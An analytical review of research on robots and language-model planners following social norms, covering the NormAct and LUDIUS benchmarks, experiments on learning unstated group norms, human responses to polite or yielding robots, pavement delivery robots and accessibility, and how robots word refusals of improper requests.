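Zhao and colleagues' benchmark, also called NormAct, tests whether a machine acts on a norm that nobody has mentioned. It has 550 simulated scenes, 50 for each of eleven everyday tasks. As the robot's planner, a model receives a first-person picture and an instruction, and returns a list of actions such as "move to", "take" or "speak to". The robot can complete every task politely or rudely. For example, it can fetch a parcel by joining the back of a queue or by walking straight to the counter.

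The researchers ran each scene with three levels of help. With no hint, the robot receives only the task. With a category hint, it also receives a general reminder, such as "Please follow traffic rules." At the third level, it receives the specific rule, such as using the crossing. One program checks whether the robot achieved its goal, and another checks whether it followed the norm. A robot that jumps the queue therefore fails on the norm even if it collects the parcel.

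The planners were GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro. Without a hint, they reached the goal in 67.4% of trials but followed the norm in 24.7%. The table shows how often they followed the norm in some of the tasks.

| Task | No hint | Category hint | Rule stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give way to someone | 38.0% | 90.0% | 97.0% |
| Wait in a queue | 9.3% | 35.3% | 32.0% |
| Give an elderly person priority | 7.3% | 32.0% | 49.3% |
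| Avoid interrupting a conversation | 68.7% | 74.0% | 92.7% |
| Stay out of private rooms | 0.7% | 16.7% | 71.3% |
| Use the pedestrian crossing | 37.3% | 42.7% | 38.7% |
| All eleven tasks | 24.7% | 43.9% | 63.8% |

The category hint gives no specific rule, so most of its effect must come from prompting the planners to use norms they could already work out but did not always apply unprompted. For giving way, a general reminder raised compliance from 38% to 90%.

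The figures for giving way, however, come from a task in which the robot is trying to get a teddy bear and a person is standing near the bear or in the way. The robot complies if it speaks to the person before going for the bear, and speaking to the person also counts as reaching the goal. A robot that said "excuse me" and did nothing more would pass on both counts. The 97% therefore measures whether the planner asks first, and is little evidence of whether the robot would stop or step aside at the right moment.

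Many trials still failed when the instruction stated the rule, but the causes changed. The planner failed to recognise the norm in 47.3% of all trials without a hint, but in only 12.5% with the rule stated. Failures in which it sacrificed either the norm or the goal for the other rose from 6.8% to 21.9%. In one task, for example, a lost robot has to ask someone for directions without interrupting people who are talking. With the rule stated, it avoided interrupting in 92.7% of trials, but it also reached the goal in only 42.7%, down from 56.0% with no hint. The goal requires only that the robot speak to someone, so in the half of trials where it kept the norm but missed the goal, it apparently asked nobody.

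### Describing the scene or looking up the rule

Zhao and colleagues also tried other kinds of help, using only Gemini 3 Pro. One was a written description of relevant facts in the scene, such as the people already standing in line near the pickup point. Another was a set of five general norms that a search program retrieved from NormBank. A third was a hint from NormPredictor, a small model they trained to generate hints from the picture and the goal.

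| Help for Gemini 3 Pro | Goal reached | Norm followed | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.6% | 21.6% | 19.5% |
| Five norms from NormBank | 83.6% | 24.5% | 23.1% |
| Category hint | 78.9% | 43.5% | 43.5% |
| NormPredictor's hint | 74.2% | 50.2% | 46.0% |
| Description of the scene | 67.5% | 67.1% | 50.2% |
| Rule stated | 74.9% | 70.4% | 59.6% |

Describing the scene tripled compliance and worked almost as well as stating the rule. The norms from NormBank made little difference. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the main difficulty is identifying what matters in a scene, and that adding general norms would help less.

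The comparison favours the descriptions somewhat, because people wrote them knowing which norm applied. A description that mentions the queue already picks out much of what the planner would otherwise have to notice. Some go further, such as the one for private rooms, which comes close to stating the norm by telling the planner to consider whether it should enter a bedroom even though the door is open. Nobody checked separately whether the five norms from NormBank were relevant, so the poor result could be due to a bad search, a planner that can't use general rules, or both.

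NormPredictor is better evidence that a machine can learn to notice which norms apply, because it had to find the relevant facts itself. It identified the right norm in 67.3% of scenes. When the researchers hid the picture and it had to guess from the goal alone, the planner's compliance fell from 50.2% to 36.7%.

All the scenes are computer-generated, and each episode ends after at most three rounds of planning. Zhao and colleagues say the norms aren't culturally universal. The instructions also treat the planner as a person, as in "You feel hungry and want to eat the bread on the table." The norm in that task is to wash the plate afterwards, which no planner did without a hint. People may expect different manners from a robot, much as Lumer and Buschmeier's respondents thought a robot colleague had a different standing from a human one.

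### Household rules in LUDIUS

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *LUDIUS*, tested newer models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. Each model controlled a simulated household robot through 750 scored episodes from six different weeks of home life. The residents, played partly by another language model, responded to what the robot said and did.

Several episodes involve house rules. In one home, nobody may use speakers after 10 p.m., though the television may run silently with captions. At 11.10 p.m. a resident asks for the news. The robot passes if it turns the television on silently with captions, and fails if it breaks the rule or refuses the request. It therefore can't pass by doing nothing, whereas in NormAct a robot could apparently avoid interrupting anyone by never asking for directions.

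A set of 100 episodes follows a family celebrating Seollal, the Korean Lunar New Year. GPT-6 Astra passed 85% of them and Claude Fable 5.2 passed 87%, compared with 37% for the much older GPT-4o. Kim and colleagues then reversed the customs in 11 episodes, such as by requiring the robot to serve children before elders. Seven models had passed these episodes a total of 57 times under the original customs, and they still passed in 56 of those cases after the reversal. The models were following the household's rules, even where these contradicted the usual custom.

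But the benchmark gives the robot these rules beforehand, so the results are closer to NormAct's trials with a stated rule than to those without a hint. They don't show whether the newer models would notice a norm nobody had told them about.

The newer models were weaker where they had to reconcile what different people wanted. In one kind of episode, the robot is on an errand and finds a resident standing in a doorway, talking on the phone. The robot should ask to squeeze past and then finish the errand. It fails if it pushes through or waits forever. Kim and colleagues class this skill as negotiation and persuasion, one of the three weakest of the fifteen they measured. Pass rates for those three averaged between 63% and 68% across the best model from each of six developers. Every model also scored lowest in the week of requests that affect several people, where GPT-6 Astra led with 77%.

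Whether a robot acts on a good decision also depends on the software around the model. In three households, GPT-5.6 Sol passed 46% of the episodes with a bare interface and 80% with better-organised commands, a searchable memory and fuller instructions. The better-organised commands made the biggest difference. Without them, the model often wrote a suitable reply but never issued the command to say it aloud.

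A physical robot would face problems that neither benchmark includes. LUDIUS supplies panoramic still images, identifies the speaker and lets the two sides take turns, while NormAct labels the objects in view. Neither includes motor control. At a real doorway, people settle who goes first in a second or two by slowing down, glancing or turning a shoulder, so a robot that correctly decides to wait is already in the way if it decides two seconds late.

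### Why silly rules matter

A machine could work out some norms by thinking about their purpose. Letting someone with a pushchair pass saves them trouble, and keeping quiet in a patient's room lets the patient rest. But thinking about people's welfare wouldn't tell a robot how a group greets people or dresses for dinner. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, McKane Andrus and Gillian Hadfield called such rules "silly rules" in a 2018 paper. They don't affect anyone's material well-being, yet people take them seriously and enforce them.

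*Reading the Room* (Wynn, Satija and colleagues, including Hadfield, 2026) argues that almost any rule can last if a group punishes people who break it, so etiquette can be arbitrary. The disapproval that keeps Bicchieri's roommates cleaning could just as well uphold a rule about which shelf the towels go on.

They also cite the 2018 paper for the view that silly rules help keep a system of norms stable. One explanation is that such rules help people learn whether a group enforces its norms. People have chances to break a dress code every day, and doing so causes little harm. A newcomer who sees colleagues tease a man about his shorts learns that this group enforces its rules, and can expect it to enforce the important ones too. If nobody reacts, she learns that enforcement is weak before anything serious depends on it.

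On that view, a robot that ignored a greeting ritual because it served no purpose could give people reason to wonder which other rules it would ignore. The courtesy term wouldn't prevent this, because it penalizes effects such as delay and discomfort, and skipping a greeting doesn't delay anyone. The robot would have to learn the ritual from how people behave and react.

### A newcomer that has to read the room

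Wynn and colleagues tested whether language models can learn this way. They invented 48 norms that were unlikely to have appeared as norms in the models' training data, such as including a smiley face, writing fewer than 30 words, or replacing "a" with the made-up word "velmish". Two agents running GPT-5-nano already followed one of these norms when a newcomer running Gemma-3 4B, a small model, joined them to discuss difficult exam questions over three rounds.

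If the newcomer's message follows the norm, the others share their reasoning, which helps it answer correctly. Otherwise, they reply only "No response" and don't explain why, much as people often shut out someone who breaks a norm without saying what was wrong. Over 50 questions, the newcomer goes from mostly watching the others to mostly taking part.

Even with a record of its last ten discussions, the newcomer rarely followed the norm and answered fewer than 30% of the exam questions correctly. Its small size doesn't fully explain this, because replacing it with a version of Claude Sonnet, a much stronger model, didn't solve the problem.

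The researchers then added a "normative module", a separate step in which a model edits the newcomer's message before it goes out. They tried four designs:

- **Direct edit** rewrites the message to match the patterns in past conversations, without stating a rule.
- **Infer and edit** first writes down what the rule seems to be, then applies it.
- **Contrastive** compares messages that the group accepted with ones it rejected.
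- **Theory of mind** keeps a record of what each member seems to believe and enforce.

All four helped, but unevenly. Direct edit was the most reliable and followed the norm about 61% of the time. Infer and edit reached 63% when the module ran on Gemma 4 31B, a mid-sized model, but only 12% on GPT-5-nano and 6% on Qwen3 8B. The modules could add a symbol or fixed phrase fairly easily but had difficulty using a word an exact number of times.

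Part of the gain may come from the modules' instructions, which tell the model to look for a rule or a shared pattern. The newcomer with only a memory doesn't get that instruction. Planners in NormAct similarly behaved better when a category hint indicated that a norm was involved.

Some of the results also suggest that the modules weren't really learning rules. With one combination of module and model, the newcomer followed the norm of starting with "gramblix" 62% of the time but the norm of starting with "zorbax" less than 2%, even though anyone who had grasped the first rule would find the second no harder.

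### Copying habits along with norms

People also have personal habits that nobody enforces. Wynn and colleagues gave the existing members some such habits, such as always including a star or the word "side", and checked whether the newcomer copied them. The better a module was at following the norm, the more habits it tended to copy. In one case the only norm was to include a lightning bolt, but the module's written version of the rule also required a star, "side" and "velmish", and assigned each a function in the text.

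Copying everything is reasonable when it has no drawback, since the real norm will be somewhere in the mixture. The researchers therefore added a drawback by limiting the newcomer to 200 words and giving the other members long-winded habits, such as opening with a sonnet or setting out twelve numbered steps. Earlier research cited in the paper found that preschool children copy fewer pointless actions when copying has a drawback. The modules had information about the word limit but mostly kept copying. When the module ran on Gemma 4 31B, the best model tried, accuracy and norm-following both fell by more than half.

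To tell a norm from a habit, the newcomer had to notice that a member who never used a star still got answers. Wynn and colleagues suggest building systems that test whether the group would have rejected a message without one of its features. The modules ran on small and mid-sized models, so the results don't show whether the largest current ones could do this. But *EgoGapBench* found a related weakness in models choosing what to do in real video. They tended to pick actions visible in the scene.

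A robot in a hospital would get much less consistent feedback. The agents in the experiment rejected every message that broke the norm, but a person whose path the robot blocked might sigh, step round it or do nothing. A robot that copied the porters could learn to wait for pushchairs, as most of them do, but it could also learn to prop open a fire door after seeing one porter do it.

A robot could, however, ask people what the rule is. Wynn and colleagues deliberately ruled out explanations, because a newcomer that is told the rule only has to follow an instruction, but a real robot need not work under that restriction. When given a rule, the planners in NormAct and the newer models in LUDIUS did much better than the NormAct planners did without one, so a robot that noticed people's irritation and asked a porter what it had done wrong could avoid much of the problem. It would still have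 to notice the irritation, and it could practise in Malle and colleagues' game, in which people explain a robot's mistakes to it.

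## How do people respond to robots that are polite or give way?

In most experiments on robot manners, people meet a robot or watch a video of one, then fill in a questionnaire about how much they liked it, trusted it or felt at ease. Fewer experiments measure behaviour, such as whether people help the robot, do what it asks or let it go first. People's opinions don't always match their behaviour. In a test of a robot exercise coach, people disliked the rude version but performed better with it, probably because it challenged them.

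### What people expect before they meet a robot

When asked in advance, people don't expect much tact from a robot. For *Should robots be polite?*, Lumer and Buschmeier (2023) interviewed 17 German speakers, most of them students. The interviewer first discussed politeness between people, then unveiled a Furhat, a talking robot head, and asked how the participant thought it would speak.

Participants said that people use politeness to get help, build relationships and avoid making anyone lose face. They expected the robot to use polite language according to rules and for practical purposes, without those social motives. People in a 2019 study by Clark and colleagues, which involved no robot, similarly thought that conversation with a machine should stick to the task.

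People who interact with a robot usually think better of it if it is polite. Lumer and Buschmeier cite experiments in which politeness made robots more likeable, persuasive or trusted, and point to Ribino's 2023 review for many more. This may be partly because people who only imagine a robot picture a tool, while people who meet one respond to its face and voice. Clark's group later found that people accept indirect and polite language more readily from a machine with a humanlike voice. The interviews therefore show what would surprise people, but people might still like it.

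### Polite speech and opinions of the robot

Salem, Ziadee and Sakr (2013) compared a blunt robot receptionist with one that used positive politeness. The robot made small talk in one task and gave directions in the other. People thought better of the polite receptionist in both, but its politeness didn't affect performance in the directions task.

In *Exploratory evaluation of politeness in human-robot interaction*, Kumar, Itzhak and colleagues (2021) tested Lakoff's three rules of politeness (do not impose, give options, be friendly) on a robot arm that lays a table. In its plain mode, the arm set out dishes for a dairy meal and displayed "finish". In its polite mode, it welcomed the user, asked when to start and which dishes to use, offered to change them afterwards, and said thank you. Thirty engineering students and 20 adults aged 66 to 89 tried both modes and rated them from 1 to 5.

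| Average rating | Students, plain | Students, polite | Older adults, plain | Older adults, polite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction | 2.22 | 4.20 | 2.82 | 3.25 |
| Trust | 3.58 | 4.33 | 3.80 | 4.05 |
| Enjoyment | 3.04 | 3.97 | 3.73 | 3.98 |

The three differences were statistically significant only for the students. Only half of the older adults noticed any difference between the modes they tried. Kumar and colleagues suspect that the older adults were too absorbed in watching the arm. Heart rate, the only measure that wasn't self-reported, didn't change significantly with politeness in either group.

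The polite arm was also more useful, because it let people choose the meal and the time, whereas the plain one set the table for a dairy meal regardless of what they wanted. Among the students, satisfaction showed by far the largest gain, as one would expect if they were pleased to get the right plates. Lakoff's rules make it hard to separate politeness from usefulness, because a robot can't give people options without giving them some control over the result.

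The same laboratory, at Ben-Gurion University of the Negev in Israel, later ran eight experiments with 203 people, using the arm and a small wheeled robot that fetched cutlery on a tray. Some people met the robots and others watched videos. Enjoyment and satisfaction rose with the number of politeness rules the robot applied. People trusted the robot more with one rule than with none, but three rules didn't increase trust significantly further. About 76% of the younger adults and 49% of the older ones preferred the politest version, while 27% of the older adults preferred the version with no rules. The polite versions again gave people extra choices, and the researchers measured only opinions.

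More politeness isn't always better. In one comparison of ways to remind a busy person to take medicine, the results favoured negative politeness, or a mixture of negative and positive, over positive politeness alone. This fits Brown and Levinson's account, since an interruption threatens a person's freedom to act more than their wish for approval. In a study of a healthcare robot, polite gestures made people more likely to comply, but too much politeness put them off.

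### Who gets the lift?

Babel, Welsch and colleagues (2024), in *A Robot Jumping the Queue*, tested whether politeness makes people more likely to yield to a robot when they have something to lose. They showed 335 English speakers, recruited online, first-person videos in which the participant arrives at a small lift with heavy shopping and little time. A humanoid robot delivering food arrives too, and the lift can carry only one of them.

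Before the encounter, the researchers told some participants that the robot would give priority to humans, and told others that it was dominant and wouldn't always do so. The robot then said either "Would you please let me go first?" or "Let me go first!", and in both cases explained that the food would get cold. Participants chose who should go first, and those who let the robot go had to wait 30 seconds in front of the screen. Participants then saw the robot either take the lift or wait, which might not match their choice.

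People found the polite robot more acceptable and more trustworthy than the commanding one. The command also provoked more reactance, the anger and resistance people feel when someone threatens their freedom to choose. A robot that took the lift was less acceptable than one that waited. Asking politely didn't make up for this when people had expected the robot to wait.

The table shows how many people chose to let the robot go first.

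| What people expected and then saw | Polite request | Command |
|---|---|---|
| Expected it to wait, and it waited | 68% | 50% |
| Expected it to wait, but it went first | 62% | 56% |
| Expected it to go first, and it did | 83% | 65% |

The polite request did better in every row, but Babel and colleagues tested each row separately, with fewer than 60 people in each group, and found no significant difference. They concluded that politeness made the robot more acceptable but no more effective. Taken together, the rows suggest that it was also more effective. They average 71% for the polite request and 57% for the command, and with about 165 people on each side, a gap that large would arise by chance only about once in a hundred times. A calculation made after seeing the results is weaker evidence than a planned test, but the experiment doesn't show that politeness leaves behaviour unchanged.

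The paper also argues that expectations matter more than wording. In the same figures, 74% of people who expected a dominant robot let it go first, compared with 59% of those who expected it to wait. This gap of 15 percentage points is about the same as the 14-point gap for politeness.

Asking at all may have mattered more than either. When the robot said nothing, 34% to 48% of people let it go first, depending on the group. When it asked, 50% to 83% did. However, the silent trial always came first, so some people may have given way in the second trial because they had already gone first.

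People also treated the robot as having less claim to the lift than a human. When participants expected the robot to wait, and it asked politely and did wait, 68% let it go first, but 86% said they would do so for a human courier who behaved the same way. Participants only imagined the courier, though, so they may have overstated how generous they would be.

In a 2022 lift study, Babel's group found that people considered a polite request acceptable and effective. They thought a command was rude, but it worked when a machine-like robot gave it and not when a humanoid one did. Other researchers have had more success with politeness than the 2024 paper reports. *The Unspoken Rules of Engagement* (Lawrence, 2023) reviews 69 studies of social norms in robots and describes four in which polite robots made a better impression and got more compliance, regardless of culture or language.

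People's opinions of a robot can also fail to predict their behaviour when its request is strange. In another study in Lawrence's review, a robot gave people odd instructions, such as to throw letters in the bin or water a house plant with orange juice. People were just as likely to comply whether or not they thought the robot was reliable and trustworthy.

Babel and colleagues suggest that people may need to stop thinking of service robots as inferiors for the robots to do their jobs. But they warn that an assertive robot could harm older people who need the lift, or people who can't stand for long. Giving way delayed everyone in the experiment by the same 30 seconds, but in a real building it would be much harder on some people than on others. Even if a robot has learned that 83% of people let it go first, it can't tell from that figure whether a particular person can easily wait.

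### When a robot needs help

A robot that can't press a lift button or open a door has to ask someone to do it. Such a request interrupts people and usually offers them nothing in return, so it threatens their negative face. In *Help Me Please*, Srinivasan and Takayama (2016) studied politeness strategies for these requests. They varied the robot's familiarity, its status and the size of the favour, which closely match the terms in Brown and Levinson's formula.

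People seem to care who is asking as well as how. *Robots That Successfully Elicit Help from Humans* describes an experiment by Yamamoto and colleagues in which people responded well when a human made the request through a remote dialogue system, but ignored a command from the robot itself. Babel and colleagues cite earlier studies in which people were less willing to help a robot when they had a competing task of their own, even if the robot's task was more urgent.

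The timing of a robot's request for help matters too. Nanavati, Mavrogiannis and colleagues modelled how helpful people in an office are likely to be in *Modeling Human Helpfulness with Individual and Contextual Factors for Robot Planning*, so that a robot could take this into account when planning. A robot may annoy people if it asks too often or at the wrong moment, but it may not finish its work if it asks too rarely. It could sometimes do better by waiting until the person is free.

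A robot that needs help also has to choose whom to ask. *Somebody help me, please?!* (2018) advises robots in public places to approach people who are already looking at them, and not to turn first to children, elderly people or people with physical disabilities, because a robot has great difficulty telling whether they are able to help. In factories, a robot should also avoid asking anyone who is busy or carrying something. These rules spare people an awkward refusal, but a robot that always passed over wheelchair users would be assuming that they can't help.

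A robot's requests in public also go wrong in ways a questionnaire wouldn't reveal. Researchers studying help-seeking in public encountered angry outbursts, unexpected group behaviour and refusals that were hard to interpret. For example, someone who laughs and walks on may have refused, or may not have realised the robot was serious.

### Moving aside early enough

A robot that gives way without speaking has to make its intention clear by how it moves. In *Look Further*, Shiba, Obata and colleagues (2026) studied this with a delivery robot built for Toyota Woven City, a test town in Japan. The robot is 65 centimetres wide and 1.25 metres tall, and moves at 0.4 metres per second, about a third of walking pace.

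A pilot with ten people compared three ways for a robot to pass someone in a straight corridor. The robot could stop, keep to one side the whole way, or drive down the middle and then move over. Participants generally rated stopping lowest. Some were nervous when the robot kept to one side, because they couldn't tell whether it would suddenly change position, and they preferred to see it move over.

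People's reactions depended on the distance at which it did so. At two or four metres, the movement was abrupt and made people feel less safe. Six metres still felt uncomfortably close, and some people found the movement confusing at ten metres, so the researchers settled on eight.

These distances are much larger than anyone's personal space, but the person and the robot keep approaching each other while the robot moves over. In one recorded run, the gap shrank by about five metres during the encounter. If that happened again, a robot that started moving over at eight metres would end up about three metres from the person, and one that started at six would end up about one metre away. At ten metres, people may not think the robot is moving because of them, since it could simply be turning.

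The main study took place in a mock-up corridor with 42 employees of the company that developed the robot. It compared moving over at eight metres with three behaviours in which the robot was already on the left: keeping a constant speed, slowing down within 1.2 metres of the person, and stopping at that distance. At normal walking speed, a person meeting this robot covers the last 1.2 metres in about 0.7 seconds. A robot that waits until then to react gives the person almost no time to understand what it is doing, while one that reacts at eight metres gives them more than four seconds.

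The early move scored 5.15 out of 7 for safety, 5.49 for smoothness and 5.43 for politeness. People rated it significantly safer and smoother than all three alternatives. They also rated it significantly more polite than slowing down or keeping a constant speed, but not significantly more polite than stopping. People didn't reach the end of the corridor any faster with it. One participant still felt it was efficient because the robot left more room, and disliked it when the robot stopped because "it also kind of stops me".

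The early-moving robot also ended up 20 centimetres nearer the wall than the others, which gave people more room to pass. The ratings could therefore reflect the wider gap as well as the earlier signal. To separate these effects, the researchers would need to test a robot that moved over just as far at 1.2 metres, or one that moved early but left the narrower gap.

People rate stopping more highly when they only watch the robot. In a web survey by Tsui and colleagues, people who saw video clips of robots passing someone rated stopping as the most polite and most trustworthy behaviour. A viewer sees the robot give up its own progress, but doesn't have to get round it as a person in a narrow corridor would. This may not be the whole explanation, because the survey also used different robots, but it is a reason to be careful with studies of yielding in which participants don't walk past a robot.

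At a blind corner, where the robot couldn't see the person eight metres ahead, moving early lost its advantage and none of the robot's behaviours was clearly best. Many participants barely noticed a difference between them. Shiba and colleagues suggest adding lights or sounds, because movement alone may not be enough at corners.

Some people preferred the robot to continue smoothly and were happy to step round it themselves, while others wanted a clear sign that it had detected them. The robot's early move satisfied both groups in the straight corridor because it was gradual but easy to notice.

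Other studies in Lawrence's review also support clear signals. People understood a robot better when it turned its body in the direction it was about to go, and were more willing to let it pass when it gave an unambiguous spoken instruction. Sometimes a robot is clearer when it doesn't copy people. At a lift, people found a robot less intrusive when it took a fixed position outside the queue, perhaps because they could see at once that it wasn't competing for their place.

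### Speed, distance and time to collision

Jafari, Nguyen and Liu (2026), in *Empirical Prediction of Pedestrian Comfort in Mobile Robot–Pedestrian Encounters*, studied which features of a robot's movement make people uncomfortable. Thirty-two volunteers aged 23 to 41 each walked towards a robot five times in a corridor 3.2 metres wide. For half the volunteers the robot moved at 1.4 metres per second, roughly walking pace, and for the other half at 2.8, about the speed of a jog. A hidden operator steered the robot, but the volunteers thought it was driving itself. After each pass they rated their comfort from 1 to 5.

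Average comfort was 4.04 at the lower speed and 3.56 at the higher one. People also felt more comfortable when the robot stayed further away, with the biggest drop in comfort at around half a metre. Comfort was most strongly linked to projected time to collision, which is how long the person and robot would take to collide if both carried on as they were.

Time to collision combines distance and speed. If a person walking at 1.34 metres per second and the slower robot are two metres apart and heading straight for each other, they would collide in 0.73 seconds. With the faster robot, it would take 0.48 seconds. A planner that only enforces a fixed personal space, as early proxemic designs did, would treat the two situations as equally polite because the distance is the same.

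None of these links was strong. On a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 is the maximum, time to collision scored 0.27, the closest distance 0.22 and speed 0.21. How widely the robot passed to the side and how sharply it turned had no significant effect. The analysis counted each of the 158 usable trials as separate evidence, although they came from only 32 people, which makes the results look more certain than they are.

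Jafari and colleagues then combined six measurements to predict whether a person was comfortable, meaning a rating of 4 or 5. The predictions were right in 96 of the 145 trials with complete data, or 66%. But people were comfortable in 95 of those trials, so always predicting comfort would have been right almost as often.

The predictor is still somewhat informative. When it predicted comfort, 78% of people were comfortable, compared with 49% when it didn't. A planner could use it to rank possible paths, but not to decide whether a particular person minds. These figures may overstate the predictor's accuracy, because the researchers tested it on the same trials they used to build it. They acknowledge this and recommend testing it on new data.

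A robot that maximised a comfort term in its cost function would learn to use the speeds and distances that volunteers in their twenties and thirties had tolerated in a wide corridor. It would treat someone who flinches the same as someone who doesn't, unless it also watched how people reacted.

### Who took part, and for how long

Much of the research on social norms in robots involves no people. For his review, Lawrence searched five databases up to February 2023 and read 204 papers in full, but excluded 118 of them because they had no user study. He also left out self-driving cars, so the review covers robots in corridors, homes and laboratories.

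Robots that followed norms generally got better ratings in the 69 remaining studies, but there were exceptions. In one study, a robot that kept an exaggerated distance seemed more intelligent but no more likeable. In another, people adjusted their own behaviour more when a human came too close than when a robot did, which suggests that they apply slightly different norms to humans and robots.

Lawrence found too few studies with direct contact, repeated meetings or comparisons between cultures, and too much reliance on questionnaires. These gaps affect the experiments described above. Babel's participants met the robot only on a screen, and 93% of them had no experience with robots. Shiba's participants worked for the robot's maker, and Jafari's were volunteers already inclined to trust mobile robots, so both groups may have been unusually forgiving.

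Novelty may have made people's responses more or less favorable, and none of these experiments lasted long enough to tell which. A robot's first "thank you" may charm people and the fiftieth may annoy them, but residents who meet the same delivery robot every morning may learn what its lane change means and come to value it more.

Few studies examine culture, and a result from one country may not carry over to another. Only four of the studies on following norms concerned cultural norms. In one of them, Chinese participants were more likely than Americans to trust a robot that communicated implicitly, which fit Chinese norms. The polite direction to move can also depend on the country. Shiba's robot moves to the left because people in Japan usually keep left, and the researchers excluded anyone who had lived there for less than a year. In a country where people keep right, the same early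 move could put the robot in someone's path.

Physical measurements can add to what people report, but they need care. In an experiment, Lawrence had people compete with a robot in a scavenger hunt while sensors recorded their skin conductance and heartbeat. For one group, the robot stole the participant's object, damaged boxes marked "fragile", made a disruptive noise in a shared laboratory and used part of the participant's turn.

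That group trusted the robot less, enjoyed the game less and felt more discomfort, and their sensor readings also changed. Kumar's table-laying robot produced no such change in heart rate, probably because theft upsets people more than a missing greeting does. Designers therefore can't assume that small lapses in manners have the same effects as serious ones.

### Delivery robots on pavements

Pedestrians encounter robots on the pavement without having agreed to. In June 2026, *Arlington’s new delivery robots prompt mix of curiosity, annoyance from locals* (Egitto, 2026) reported on a fleet that had begun carrying Uber Eats orders in Arlington, Virginia, the week before. Passers-by were mostly curious and took photographs, while residents gave the robots mixed reviews online. A spokesperson for Avride, which runs the robots, said people in other cities had reacted similarly.

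A company has an interest in describing its launches this way. People's reactions in the first week are also a poor guide to how they will feel once the robots are a normal part of traffic, and people who stop to photograph a robot aren't in a hurry to get past it. By September, McClure (2026) complained in *The Biggest Issues With Delivery Robots Are Exactly What You'd Think* that the robots too often fail to understand the rules of the road or the pavement.

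These reports show that some people object, but not how many, or how often a robot gets in someone's way. To find out, an observer would have to watch the same stretches of pavement for weeks and record who gives way, how long it takes them, and whether they have to step into the road. Complaints would not include people who go round the robot each day without complaining, or those who have started taking another route.

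Giving way to a robot is harder for some people than for others. A person on foot can turn sideways or step off the kerb, but a wheelchair user may have to go back to the last dropped kerb, and someone with a white cane may not know which way the robot is about to move. If a designer bases the robot's courtesy term on the delay to an average pedestrian, the robot will underestimate the burden on these people. Suppose, with invented figures, that going round the robot takes most people one second but takes a wheelchair user 40, and that the robot would lose five seconds by reversing. It should reverse for the wheelchair user, but with the average figure it would stay where it was.

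The corridor experiment shows that a polite design can easily leave some people out. For the behaviours in which the robot kept to the left throughout, Shiba's team positioned it to leave 70 centimetres of walking space, based on the width across a large man's forearms. American accessibility standards require a clear route at least 36 inches (about 91 centimetres) wide. Moving the robot 20 centimetres nearer the wall would widen the gap to about 90 centimetres, so even the version people rated most highly would leave a wheelchair user slightly less space than the standard requires.

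Changing lanes will not help where the pavement is too narrow for a robot and a wheelchair to pass each other. The robot would have to notice the wheelchair early and wait where there is room, or reverse to the last wide place. Shiba's team plan to include children, elderly people and people with disabilities in future studies. They could begin by testing whether moving over at eight metres still works for someone who needs longer to react or more room to turn.

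## How should a robot refuse an order or object to bad behaviour?

Suppose a dispatcher orders a delivery robot to push past a woman with a pushchair. The dispatcher would lose little face if the robot refused because its battery was flat, but a refusal on moral grounds implies that he wanted something wrong. Softer wording would spare his face, but a very soft refusal may suggest to him and anyone listening that the order was acceptable.

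In *Tact in Noncompliance* (2019), Jackson, Wen and Williams propose that the worse the order, the more face-threatening the robot's refusal should be. They consider only the person's face, because they assume that a robot has none to lose. Much of the research on robot refusals comes from their group at the Colorado School of Mines, and most of it uses short staged scenes that people watch and rate.

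### A hint and a wallet

Jackson and colleagues tested the rule by showing online videos to 58 Americans. In the videos, a humanoid robot called Pepper teaches two students to play Battleship. When one student leaves to take a phone call, the other asks the robot either to give a hint about how to win or to look for money in the absent student's wallet.

The robot either asks whether the student is sure about making such a request, which expresses disapproval indirectly, or rebukes the student: "You shouldn't ask me to look in her wallet. It's wrong!" Every participant saw all four combinations.

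| Request | Indirect question | Rebuke |
|---|---|---|
| Give a hint | About right | Too harsh |
| Look in the wallet | Not harsh enough | About right |

The pattern fits the rule, but the evidence that the rebuke was too harsh for the hint is much stronger than the evidence that the question was too soft for the wallet. The data were about 89,000 times more likely if the rebuke was too harsh than if it was appropriate. The ratio for the question being too soft was less than three, which is weak evidence. Rebuking someone for wanting a hint was also the only combination that clearly made people like the robot less. Jackson and colleagues therefore advise designers to err on the side of softness.

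They had also expected the rebuke to make the orders seem less permissible, but the wording made no difference to that. Both replies conveyed disapproval, so the experiment couldn't show what happens when a robot seems willing to go along with an order.

### Direct and indirect refusals

People have many ways of softening a refusal, and some of them may sound odd coming from a machine. Mott, Fanganello and Williams (2024), in *What a Thing to Say!*, tested four, based on Brown and Levinson's strategies. They asked 31 people at their university to play Riley, who is building a circuit with a colleague called Sam and a talking robot head. While Sam is out of the room, Riley makes improper requests:

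- to hand over the code that Sam needs in order to get paid
- to cheat by taking five minutes off the team's recorded time
- to agree that Sam is unqualified for the work
- to play a prank by pretending not to recognise Sam

Each participant heard all four replies to all four requests. *We Don’t Ask Such Things* (Mott, Smith and colleagues, 2026) repeated the study online with 200 people, who each watched four videos. The table gives average ratings out of 7.

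| Strategy | Reply | Appropriate, 2024 | Effective, 2024 | Appropriate, 2026 | Effective, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bald statement | "No, that is absolutely wrong. Your request is unacceptable." | 5.11 | 5.32 | 5.76 | 5.17 |
| Negative politeness | An apology, then "on this team, we don't ask such things" | 5.85 | 5.00 | 6.14 | 5.13 |
| Positive politeness | "Hey friend", then a joke about getting everyone into trouble | 4.62 | 4.12 | 5.24 | 4.63 |
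| Off-record hint | "I'm surprised you asked that! What a thing to say." | 4.62 | 3.65 | 5.14 | 4.05 |

In both studies, people preferred the bald statement and the formal apology to the chummy reply and the vague one. Mott and colleagues conclude that people expect a robot to adjust its politeness but not to copy human speech exactly. A robot that calls Riley "friend" may seem insincere or to be claiming a closeness it doesn't have.

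They recommend a policy called "bounded proportionality", in which the robot matches its harshness to the offence but uses only direct language. It speaks baldly about material harm, such as tampering with someone's pay, and apologises formally when the offence is social, such as a cruel remark. In the 2024 ratings, the two replies were about equally appropriate for the pay tampering (5.77 and 5.87), but the formal apology was clearly better for the cruel remark (5.68 against 4.45).

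The replication supports the "bounded" part of this policy better than the "proportionality" part. The 2026 study found no clear sign that the most appropriate reply depended on the request. Overall, people thought the formal apology was more appropriate than the bald statement and about as effective, so on those two measures a robot could use the apology every time.

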